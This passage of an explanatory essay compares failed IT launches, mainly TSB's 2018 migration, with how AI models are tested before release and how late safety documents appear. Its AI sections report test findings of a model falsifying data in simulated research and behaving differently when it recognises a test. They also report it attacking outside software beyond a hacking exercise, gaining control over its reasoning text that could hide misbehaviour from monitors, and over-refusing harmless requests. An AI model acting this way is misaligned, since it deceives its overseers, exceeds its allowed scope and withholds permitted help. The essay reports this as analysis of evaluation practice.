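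As April approached, managers met more often to decide which functions the bank could not open without. They postponed others or found manual workarounds, which they hired extra staff to carry out. Postponing functions can be a sensible way to use limited time, since a defect in one that customers won't see until July no longer counts against an April launch. But according to Tech Monitor, Slaughter and May found that TSB also lowered its target for the number of customers internet banking could serve after the system failed to meet it.

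TSB and the lawyers at Slaughter and May disagreed about how many defects remained at launch. On 10 April the project's list had 5,359 defects, 840 of them in the two most serious categories. Slaughter and May counted 4,424 still open at launch. TSB counted 4,396 but argued that only 98 were relevant to the move, and the lawyers replied that the bank had wrongly excluded whole categories. QA Financial reports from the same investigation that more than 2,000 testing-related defects remained at launch, while the board had heard of about 800. These totals probably cover different kinds of defect, and TSB's figure of 98 depends almost entirely on which defects the bank excluded.

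Some warnings did reach the board. After one member asked whether the project had kept to its guiding principles, executives acknowledged in a paper on 10 April that it had broken three of them. The board asked them for an overall assessment of whether the testing had been adequate, but did not press them on the missing regression tests. They promised the assessment for 18 April, the day of the decision.

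When the board met that day, it had a 972-page memo recommending the launch. Four of the 12 statements were still missing, and eight functions that TSB considered essential had either not passed their tests or had no agreed workaround. The board left final approval to a smaller committee, on the condition that these problems were resolved. The committee approved the move the next day. By then, a director who wanted to stop the launch would have had to overrule the executives, the risk department and the internal auditors, all of whom supported it.

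### The launch and its cost

TSB opened the new system on the evening of Sunday 22 April and took digital banking offline again at 7 p.m. because some customers could see other people's finances. On Monday, customers tried to log in about 900,000 times. About 10% of attempts succeeded on the website and between 65% and 80% on the app. Attempted payments failed 48% of the time on the app and 59% on the website.

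Customers then telephoned TSB, which had prepared for 50% more calls than usual, but a fault in the telephone system left it with about a quarter of the lines it had expected. Those who got through to the automated menu waited about 90 minutes, and 70% of them gave up. Others went to branches, where the software was also crashing.

TSB could not go back to the old system. Its executives had known this and planned to treat the launch as an incident of the highest severity from the start. But in rehearsals they assumed that they could solve any problem within a few days, and their written instructions covered only the first 48 hours. The bank did not return to normal until 10 December.

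TSB received 225,492 complaints in the first year and paid customers about £32.7 million in redress. According to the Bank of England, the two regulators fined TSB £29.75 million and £18.9 million, after a 30% discount for agreeing to settle. Tech Monitor puts the total cost to the bank at £366 million, and QA Financial puts it at about £330 million.

Sabadell estimated savings of £160 million a year, so each month of delay would have postponed about £13 million of them. If the failure cost £330 million, a month's delay was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a failure by at least four percentage points. This rough comparison leaves out the pay of everyone working on the project for another month, and the losses and anxiety of customers. A short delay may also have been impossible, because TSB could only move on weekends it had agreed with Lloyds and other organisations.

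### What TSB and its investigators blamed

TSB rejected parts of the Slaughter and May report. It said engineers had set up the two data centres inconsistently, although the specification required them to be identical, and the board had seen no sign that customers would suffer as they did. The board had relied on assurances from executives and suppliers, nine successful rehearsals and partial launches, and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. Outside experts had also judged the project's management rigorous.

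Much of this evidence was sound, but it didn't show whether the system could cope with hundreds of thousands of people logging in on a Monday morning. The dress rehearsals tested whether TSB could transfer its customers' data within a weekend, which it did. A pilot with 1,600 people can reveal a confusing screen or a missing function, but it is too small to test that load. Computer Weekly reports that Slaughter and May also criticised the lack of tests on a suitable scale.

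IBM, which TSB called in during the first week, reported on 29 April that it had seen no evidence of rigorous criteria for going live. Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration* describes this as an initial report, and TSB later told Computer Weekly that the report was out of date. The bank did have a detailed grid of questions each department had to answer before launch. The later findings suggest that the criteria existed but that people relaxed them or accepted weak evidence that they had been met.

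The investigators also blamed decisions that had little to do with April 2018. Slaughter and May thought the board had never properly discussed whether to move nearly everything in one weekend. TSB chose this approach partly to avoid the cost of moving in stages and the confusion for customers whose accounts would be split between two systems, but it meant a fault would affect everyone at once. The FCA faulted TSB for not formally assessing at the start whether SABIS could do the job. SABIS depended on 85 other companies and had no experience of managing many British suppliers.

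Missing documents made these problems worse. TSB had agreed to accept records of how engineers had configured the data centres instead of design documents. Nobody could use those records to check that the centres matched the original design. In February 2018 TSB decided that it didn't need the full set of records either. It then had to rely more on tests to find mistakes in the data centres, but in the same weeks its staff agreed to test only one of them.

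### Government systems in Canada and Birmingham

Canada's federal government began using a pay system called Phoenix in 2016 and then paid many of its employees too much, too little or nothing. The auditor general, Michael Ferguson, reported in 2018 that the executives in charge had put the budget and the timetable ahead of a working system. When IBM, which was building Phoenix, told them that it would cost far more than the government had approved, they removed or postponed some functions, including one for retroactive pay, and shortened the schedule.

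The executives had planned to try Phoenix in one department first. The software still had serious defects when the trial was due, and they cancelled the trial instead of delaying it. They never tested the system as a whole. Ferguson also found that they had left serious problems out of their briefings to senior officials. At TSB, the board did not learn about the single data centre because the people who knew about it did not think it mattered, whereas the Phoenix executives knew that their system had significant problems. Ferguson put part of the blame on the lack of independent oversight and on a culture in which public servants obeyed and feared making mistakes.

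ArriveCAN, the app in which travellers to Canada entered their health details during the pandemic, had many release dates because the border agency updated it frequently as the health rules changed. Karen Hogan, Ferguson's successor, reported in 2024 that the agency often had no record of having tested a new version before releasing it. One version, in 2022, wrongly told thousands of travellers to quarantine. The agency explained that it had been working quickly in an emergency. Hogan accepted that it had needed to, but still faulted it for the missing records.

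Quebec's vehicle-licensing agency launched its online service, SAAQclic, in February 2023, and long queues formed outside its offices. The province's auditor general reported in 2025 that the agency had launched the service despite problems in testing, and that the project was costing far more than planned. A public commission led by Denis Gallant then questioned officials and ministers, and focused much of its attention on who had known about the rising costs.

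Birmingham City Council moved its finances to Oracle software in April 2022 and then struggled to produce reliable accounts. Its auditors, Grant Thornton, attributed much of the trouble to the council's decision to adapt the software to its existing ways of working. The adapted part that was supposed to match the council's records with its bank account did not work properly. A later launch would have helped only if the council had used the time to repair that part or replace it with Oracle's standard version.

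## How long AI models are tested before release

A later launch would have helped Birmingham only if the council had spent the extra time on repairs. The same is true of an AI model, but its repairs are harder to plan because testers may find abilities that nobody intended it to have. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested a model it released on 3 September 2026, and covers most of the usual testing steps.

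### From first test to retest

While a model is in training, its developer saves versions of it, called checkpoints. Testing before release concentrates on the last few.

Automated tests are the easiest to run. One program gives the model a large set of questions or tasks, and another marks the results. For example, OpenAI gave Astra 41 known security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measured how far the model got in turning each into a working attack.

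A model may score low on a test because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. Testers try to prevent this through elicitation, which can mean rewording the instructions, providing tools, or allowing more time. They may also use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained not to refuse. On a test of obscure laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, compared with 80% for experts, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Even after elicitation, OpenAI regards its results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

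Other testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. These safeguards include the refusals trained into the model and the separate programs that block dangerous requests. Four private organisations tested Astra this way and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

Organisations outside the developer also run their own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes two other roles for outsiders. Reviewers can assess the company's methods, and specialists can try the model on tasks from their own field and report how much it helped.

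The developer then fixes the problems the testers found. It can train the model further, adjust the programs that block requests, or restrict who may use the model. Afterwards it has to test again. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company's regression tests for Astra included jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes the process as a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing before the release decision.

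### What extra computers and staff can speed up

Computing power helps most with automated tests. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip. If the work divides evenly, a thousand such chips would finish it in just over eight days, and ten thousand would finish it in 20 hours.

Computing power also helps testers find rare behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.84).

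Long tasks are harder to speed up. OpenAI's security experts had Astra look for unknown flaws in a widely used browser, and it took 29 hours to build a working attack. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra could already divide the work among up to 64 subagents, so more machines might not have saved much time. The second run also couldn't start until someone noticed the missing protections.

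Elicitation has a similar limit, because testers choose what to try next partly based on which attempts have just failed. Several testers can follow different ideas at once, like the students who tested software separately in Mäntylä and Itkonen's experiment. But only the people already testing the model can train new testers, so Brooks's warning about newcomers applies too.

Analyzing test results requires people to read what the model did, because a score can be misleadingly high or low. In one biology test, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI's staff read the records and found that some checkpoints had worked out the number from a label containing "single_true".

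Astra's perfect score on the V8 test was also suspect. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. OpenAI could hardly have scheduled this work in advance, because the need for it became clear only from the first test's results.

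Some repairs can't begin early either. OpenAI uses programs that monitor a model's internal activity for dangerous patterns while it writes an answer. These patterns differ between models, so engineers have to train and adjust the programs separately for each one.

A developer can avoid waiting for a slow test by assuming the worst result. OpenAI did this for biology when it applied the safeguards for a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, although it said further laboratory studies might show they were unnecessary. This is a sensible way to deal with a short testing window, but scientists with harmless questions may get more refusals, and it works only for dangers the developer has already thought of.

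### A window of 28 days

Suppose a developer sets a release date 28 days after it expects the final checkpoint. One round of testing takes five days of elicitation, three of analysis and four of repair. Two rounds take 24 days and leave four for checking the last repair, finishing the system card and holding the go/no-go meeting. Then training overruns by a week and the date holds. (All the numbers are invented.)

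| Work | Original plan | After a seven-day slip |
|---|---|---|
| First elicitation | Days 1–5 | Days 8–12 |
| First analysis | Days 6–8 | Days 13–15 |
| First repair | Days 9–12 | Days 16–19 |
| Second elicitation | Days 13–17 | Days 20–24 |
| Second analysis | Days 18–20 | Days 25–27 |
| Second repair | Days 21–24 | One day available, four needed |
| Final checks and go/no-go meeting | Days 25–28 | No time left |

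The developer has lost a quarter of the window, and all of the lost time comes from the last two rows. The team can still run both rounds of tests and truthfully report that it ran every test. But if the second round reveals a serious fault, the managers learn of it on day 27 and need until day 31 to repair it.

An AI developer that finds a fault shortly before release could delay the release, or release the model and describe the fault in the system card. It could also block all requests of the kind that trigger the fault, or limit access to a few trusted customers. Blocking requests or limiting access may take only a day, which gives the developer more options than TSB had in the last week before its IT migration.

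Automation could recover some of the lost time. To finish the second repair by day 28, the team would have to save three days, for instance by cutting elicitation from 5 days to 3.5 in each round, but nobody would have time to check the repair. To restore the final four days as well, the team would have to cut elicitation to 1.5 days in each round.

External evaluations are even harder to fit in. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. That is four weeks, the entire original window. Evaluators who started on the first day would deliver their report on release day, and it would describe the model before either repair. After the slip, they would have 15 business days.

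### GPT-4o and o3

The best-known complaint about a hurried AI release concerns GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that works with text, images and speech. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May 2024, and the company did its safety testing in about a week. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which summarises the Washington Post's account, three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new procedure for testing catastrophic risks. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

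OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams. An unnamed member of the team that assesses catastrophic risks said the team had done all the tests on a compressed timetable, and that the company was rethinking its approach.

These accounts can be reconciled, since a team could run every planned test in a week and still have no time to repair a fault or repeat a test. The newspaper's sources made a good case that the date had shaped the testing, but they didn't identify a dangerous fault that longer testing would have caught. OpenAI kept the date for most of the product but postponed the model's new voice feature for further safety tests. The student-aid office had similarly postponed some of its form's functions.

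In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine OpenAI's o3, while the earlier GPT-4 was tested for six months. *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, The Decoder's summary of that report, says people involved described less thorough tests and too few resources. They said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

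The comparison is hard to interpret because GPT-4's testers probably had to invent many tests that o3's testers could reuse. The two periods may also cover different things, since a company can test a model for months but give some testers access only at the end.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The automation argument is reasonable for tests that computers can run and mark, but weaker for analysis and repair, which need people.

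OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with making biological weapons. These tests can involve fine-tuning, in which testers train a model further on specialist material to see how dangerous it could become. This work requires custom data and outside experts, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only for older, less capable models. OpenAI said that no standard required such tests and that it documented its methods openly.

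### Testing an earlier version

Critics of the o3 tests also objected that testers had worked on checkpoints that OpenAI later developed further. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

In the 28-day example, evaluators who received an earlier checkpoint two weeks before the final one would have six weeks, enough for a full evaluation and a repair. But they would be testing a slightly different model, so the usefulness of their results would depend on what changed afterwards.

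Astra provides some evidence that important properties of a model can change late in training. Models like it write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's monitoring programs check this text for signs of misbehaviour. A model that can control what it writes there may be able to hide misbehaviour from them. OpenAI found that Astra's control increased especially during reinforcement learning, the stage in which the developer rewards a model for good results. Testers who had examined only a version saved early in that stage would have underestimated this control. They would also have had little reason to expect the increase, because OpenAI had not seen this pattern in previous models.

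A model's knowledge of virology probably changes little in the last weeks of training. A sensible compromise is to run the slow, broad tests on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important ones on the final model. The developer has to reserve time for the repeats, and if the final checkpoint is late, the delay can easily use up that time.

Outside testers also need to know which version of a model they are testing. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an evaluation of Astra's predecessor by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio worked with several checkpoints and reported results for the one OpenAI had identified as representative of the planned release. It therefore relied partly on OpenAI's word, as many outside testers must unless they can compare the checkpoint they tested with the released version.

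A developer can also involve outsiders before a checkpoint is ready to test. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to propose new tests for the company's next models, with applications open until 10 January 2025. Researchers who have already written their tests can make better use of a short testing period. OpenAI said the programme did not replace its formal testing.

### How much time outsiders had in 2026

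SecureBio bases its evaluation rules on AEF-1, but it had much less time with Astra than AEF-1 recommends. OpenAI agreed to five business days, already a fraction of the time often needed under that standard, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit. NPR reports that SecureBio then received only four business days, spread over six calendar days.

The table shows what access evaluators had to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released them. "Not stated" means the published summary of the results gives no figure or description.

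| Evaluator and model | Time before release | Version tested | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra | Four business days, one fewer than agreed | Pre-release and helpful-only checkpoints, plus two versions with safeguards | Reduced scope |
| Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra | Three days, with high-volume access for two | Near-final checkpoint | Too little time, and too many signs that the model recognised the tests, for low rates of misbehaviour to mean much |
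| UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra | "Limited", days not stated | Not stated | Some tests of monitoring left unfinished |
| Irregular, GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | Not stated | No public internet access during the tests |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | Several checkpoints, including the planned release version | Safeguards tested only after a limited release |

These figures cover two models from one developer, so they don't establish what is normal in the industry. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. He thought this was too little time and expected it to get worse.

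An evaluator can still learn a lot in a few days if its tests are ready. Astra set new records on two of SecureBio's tests of virology knowledge. In a test of whether a model can get dangerous genetic sequences past the companies that make DNA to order, the helpful-only version produced the first answer to earn full marks. SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would be efficient or reliable, so it was unclear whether anyone could use it in practice.

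More time would probably have helped most with questions like this one, which arise only after testers have their first results. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, found another such question when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside software projects. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

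Astra's written reasoning often mentioned that the network might be simulated. The result is much less alarming if Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake. AISI found the possible fault too late to establish whether this was the case, and was still running further experiments when OpenAI published the finding.

Apollo had the same difficulty on a larger scale. Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 41% of samples at one of its higher settings and in 51% at the highest. Another week of the same tests would have measured those percentages more precisely. But to learn how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, Apollo would have to design more convincing tests, which takes skilled people and time.

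The developer decides how much time outside evaluators get. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that insists on 20 days may get none and lose its chance to influence the release. OpenAI's contracts require evaluators to keep unreleased models confidential and to get the company's approval before publishing, although OpenAI says it reviews their reports only for confidentiality and accuracy. An evaluator that needs more time therefore can't easily pressure the company publicly before the launch.

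Developers have good reasons to restrict access to models during testing. A model that can break into browsers is dangerous even while it is being tested, and every additional user adds to the risk of a leak. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Such requirements make testing safer but can also leave testers with fewer days than they expected.

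ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did not let the UK government's AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September 2026. Similar American organisations got access. It was the first time AISI had been excluded from such tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic offered the model only to approved partners, which limited the harm an undiscovered fault could do.

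AISI tested Astra before its release, and Anthropic gave the institute an earlier Mythos model in April. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* therefore cautions that skipping the tests may have been a single decision rather than a policy. The next few launches should make that clearer.

### How far the evidence from IT projects applies

AI development follows a similar enough order that a late checkpoint also leaves less time for the work at the end. The evidence about decisions probably applies too. An AI company's managers could get an evaluator's report too late to use it, just as TSB's department heads got their test results the day before the board met.

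The numbers from IT projects are much less useful for AI models. The parking-permit system had requirements, so an auditor could work out what share of them the testers had checked, but nobody can list everything that people might ask a general-purpose AI model to do. A developer may finish all its planned tests and still not know what share of the model's possible behaviour they cover.

In one of the experiments on time pressure, Salman and colleagues found that hurried testers concentrated even more on whether a program worked as described. This is more worrying for AI models, because their dangerous behaviour is often not covered by any description.

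The Goel-Okumoto model of when to stop testing doesn't fit AI models well either, because it assumes a fixed number of faults at the start. Further training to stop one kind of harmful answer can change how an AI model responds to many other requests, so each repair may raise or lower the number of faults. Goel-Okumoto also assumes that a fault stays the same whether or not anyone is testing, but an AI model that recognises a test may behave well during it and badly afterwards.

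Test results can also add to the work. After a round of tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra might reach the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company then had to add safeguards to its own development work as well as to the product. Officials and states kept changing the requirements for HealthCare.gov, whereas Astra's new requirements arose from what the model could do. A developer that bases its testing schedule on the last model will therefore tend to allow too little time if the new one is much more capable.

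A staged release can partly make up for a short testing period. In June 2026, Axios reported that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that a limited release was not the company's preferred long-term approach. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations.

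SecureBio tested Sol's biological safeguards after that limited release. Sol refused 66% of the high-risk requests, compared with over 90% for the best models. It was much safer to learn this while only trusted organisations had access than after millions of people had started using the model. Astra refused 83% of the high-risk requests, but it also refused about 5% of harmless ones, compared with 1% for Sol.

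The second student-aid launch was similar, with each trial larger than the last. But a small group of trusted customers may never try what a criminal would, so a lack of problems among them is weaker evidence than it was for the student form. The stages also give the developer more time only if it fixes the problems it finds before letting more people in.

A developer can more easily fix a model after release if it runs on the developer's own computers. OpenAI can change Astra's safeguards for all users without waiting for anyone to install a patch, and it can stop a conversation that its monitoring programs flag. The case for releasing early and patching later is therefore stronger for such a model than for the Windows programs whose owners missed updates. But a later fix can't undo harm that has already happened, such as somebody using the model to break into a bank.

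Developers of open-weight models can't patch them in this way because they publish the numbers that make up the model. Anyone can download a copy, remove the safeguards by training it further, and keep it for ever. OpenAI spent more time on this risk when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. It fine-tuned the model to make it as dangerous as it could, then spent several weeks having outside experts review its methods and results. It changed its fine-tuning on their advice. OpenAI sought the review because few organisations outside the large AI companies could have repeated the experiments.

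A fault in an open-weight model is likely to be more serious because nobody can withdraw the copies people have downloaded. This justifies testing open-weight models for longer before release, just as more serious faults justified longer testing in the permit example.

### Whether an AI release date was fixed

A short testing window doesn't prove that the release date was fixed. A company can test for three days and still be ready to postpone if the results are bad. To show that a date was fixed, an outsider would need to know when the company chose it, when the final checkpoint was ready, and whether bad results could have delayed the launch.

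Investigators could answer most of these questions about the student-aid form and TSB because they had the internal documents. Outsiders rarely have similar documents for an AI model. Developers often keep their planned release dates private, so a company can postpone a launch after a bad test, as some have done, without the public finding out.

GPT-4o is the clearest of these AI cases. People familiar with the launch said that OpenAI's leaders had set the date, and the party invitations suggest the company expected to keep it. But the evidence is mainly anonymous accounts, and it can't show what the leaders would have done if the tests had found something alarming. The o3 report is weaker evidence of a fixed date. Its sources described a general push to release models faster, which would shorten testing even if no release date were fixed.

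It is harder to tell why SecureBio lost a day. OpenAI may have delivered the checkpoint late and kept the launch date, which would resemble, on a smaller scale, what happened to the permit system. Setting up secure access may also have taken longer than expected. If evaluators published the days they were promised, the days they received and the date each checkpoint arrived for every model, outsiders could at least see whether late checkpoints usually led to later launches or to shorter tests.

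## Whether AI safety documents are complete at release

Until evaluators routinely publish such dates, outsiders have to judge a model's testing mainly from its system card. The developer writes the card and decides what to include and when to publish it.

### What a reader should be able to check

For each important test, a useful system card includes the result, the checkpoint tested, who ran the test, how long they had, what elicitation they used and how the result affected the decision to release.

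Suppose a model card reports only that the model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks. Readers can't tell how far the score understates what the released model can do unless the card also includes which checkpoint the testers used, how long they spent and what tools they used. Readers also can't tell whether any result could have delayed the release unless the developer decided beforehand what score would be too high.

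Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines cards and reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Samadi checks whether readers can trace the testers' measurements to the developer's conclusions, and then to its safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, readers have to take the developer's conclusion on trust, as an auditor would if a traceability record had no test results.

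*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes a way to score the test records of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human help. Each of twelve fields earns 1 point if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing. Whatever its total, a record can earn at most a "conditional" verdict if it doesn't fully identify the model, the scorer and the scope of the test, or doesn't let someone replay the test. This limit is sensible because results are of little use if nobody knows which model produced them.

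### The disputed cases of 2025

At a White House meeting in July 2023, several leading AI companies promised to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the best existing models. xAI did not join them but made a similar commitment in Seoul in May 2024, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk's xAI's newest model, Grok 4*. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released models without a safety document.

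| Model | Release | First safety document | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | Early 2025 | System card | Weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025, as an experimental model | Model card, 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None planned | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Model card, 20 August 2025 | About six weeks |

Google's explanation, as Gülen (2025) reported in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, was that it publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the "experimental" stage, and that it keeps some safety findings for a separate audit. A model that stays experimental may therefore never get a model card. There is no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro in Google DeepMind's own list, *Model cards*, where Google says it released the model only as an experiment.

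The label makes sense for a prototype that a few hundred people try. But it describes what the company intends to do with a model, while the risk depends more on how many people can use the model and what it can do.

On 2 April a Google spokesperson also told Fortune that the company had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it and that a model card was "forthcoming". Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that there was still no card a week later. The same article describes the late card for deep research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports.

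When Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an expert on AI governance called it "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). In the card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once the model series was generally available. It also promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". When Google updated the card on 9 May, it left the first promise in the introduction but removed the second.

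A longer report followed in late June. British lawmakers later accused Google of a breach of trust over the delay. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Google replied that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK government's AISI. That reply does not address the delay, since the lawmakers could not read the results of those checks when the model came out.

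OpenAI said it did not write a report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". The 2023 promise covered only models that advanced the state of the art, so OpenAI may have kept to the promise's wording. However, each company decides which of its own models count, which weakens the promise.

xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about Grok 4. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run and whether the results called for more safeguards, and for about six weeks no outsider could check.

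### The record for 2026

By 2026, developers more commonly had a card ready on release day, though their own pages often don't show whether they did.

| Model | Release | Date of the card on the developer's pages |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 14 April 2026, on Google's cloud service | 7 April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | Release month only |
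| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Announced 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 |

Argon's card seems to be 13 days late, but Google lists the date it "published or updated" each card, and an update replaces the original date. The list shows 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which implies a delay of 94 days instead of the actual 22. Google may have published Argon's card on 30 September and revised it two weeks later, and only an archived copy of the page could settle this. The entry for Gemini 3.8 Flash is better evidence because Google last changed that card on release day, so the card must have existed by then.

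Anthropic (2026) gives only the month of release in its online model summaries, so a reader can't use them to detect a delay of a few days.

Whether a document is complete at release can also depend on which release counts. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated a week before the model became generally available to Google Cloud customers, but xAI also offers its models through its own services. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to trusted organisations, so a card published on the day of the public launch would have been on time for most people but late for those organisations.

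Employees often get access to a model before its public launch. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. A safety document that is complete at public launch may therefore come too late to inform the model's first users.

### Late, thin or about another version

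A model card published after the model's release may still be good. The harm from the delay is mostly temporary, but it falls in the weeks when businesses decide whether to adopt the model and researchers look for faults in it.

A model card can also be published on time but contain too little information. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, dated August 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more about the model's limitations and acceptable uses. This avoids repetition, and the two cards are only about three weeks apart, but readers still need to know whether testers checked that the old limitations apply to the new model.

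Meta's model card for Llama 4 mentioned tests of whether the model could help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, but did not explain how Meta ran them or what they covered. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), which compares the tests that eight developers disclosed, lists this as a gap. Five of the eight, including xAI, disclosed no tests of whether their models could do AI research on their own, so xAI's Grok 4 card was incomplete as well as late.

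The Future of Life Institute counted pages in an earlier version of this comparison, from July 2025. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had 17 pages, with eight on the most severe risks and half a page on external tests. Length is a crude measure, because half a page is enough to name the testers, give their results and state how many days they had. According to the AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents hosted by MIT, Google mentioned "external raters" who tested its Gemini app but did not identify them.

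A model card is most misleading when its results come from an earlier checkpoint, because readers may not notice the problem. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), as updated on 27 June, covers the experimental version from March, the preview from May and the final release. Unless each result is labelled with its version, a reader could take a score from March as evidence about the version released in June. The institute's comparison records that the final safety tests used the released version for four of the eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. It does not record whether this was also true for the other four.

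Google has since expanded its documents. In November 2025, it published a model card and a safety report with Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company said it had included more information than before, including details on training data, distribution and intended uses. Those additions help businesses choose a model, but they don't show how long anyone tested it.

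### Scoring the documents

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

The real fall is probably smaller than the scores suggest. The researchers added new indicators, made several old ones stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31. Adding new companies can't explain that drop, but the stricter criteria might account for part of it. The index also covers much more than safety. Companies revealed least about their training data and computing power, so a developer with an excellent system card could still get a mediocre score.

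The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is closer to the question because one of its six subjects is how companies assess risk. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and answers to a survey that five companies returned. Six of the indicators covered risk assessment, including dangerous-capability tests, elicitation and external testing. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

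Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment. The reviewers noted that almost no company had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests.

The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it often can't distinguish a company that tests badly from one that publishes little. A failing grade may therefore reflect missing tests or only missing documents.

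Neither index measures how late a document was, but SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, did so for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, researchers found safety results for 31 models (3.6%). The results were available by launch for only nine (1.1%). The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the other 13 had some disclosure but no result that met the standard.

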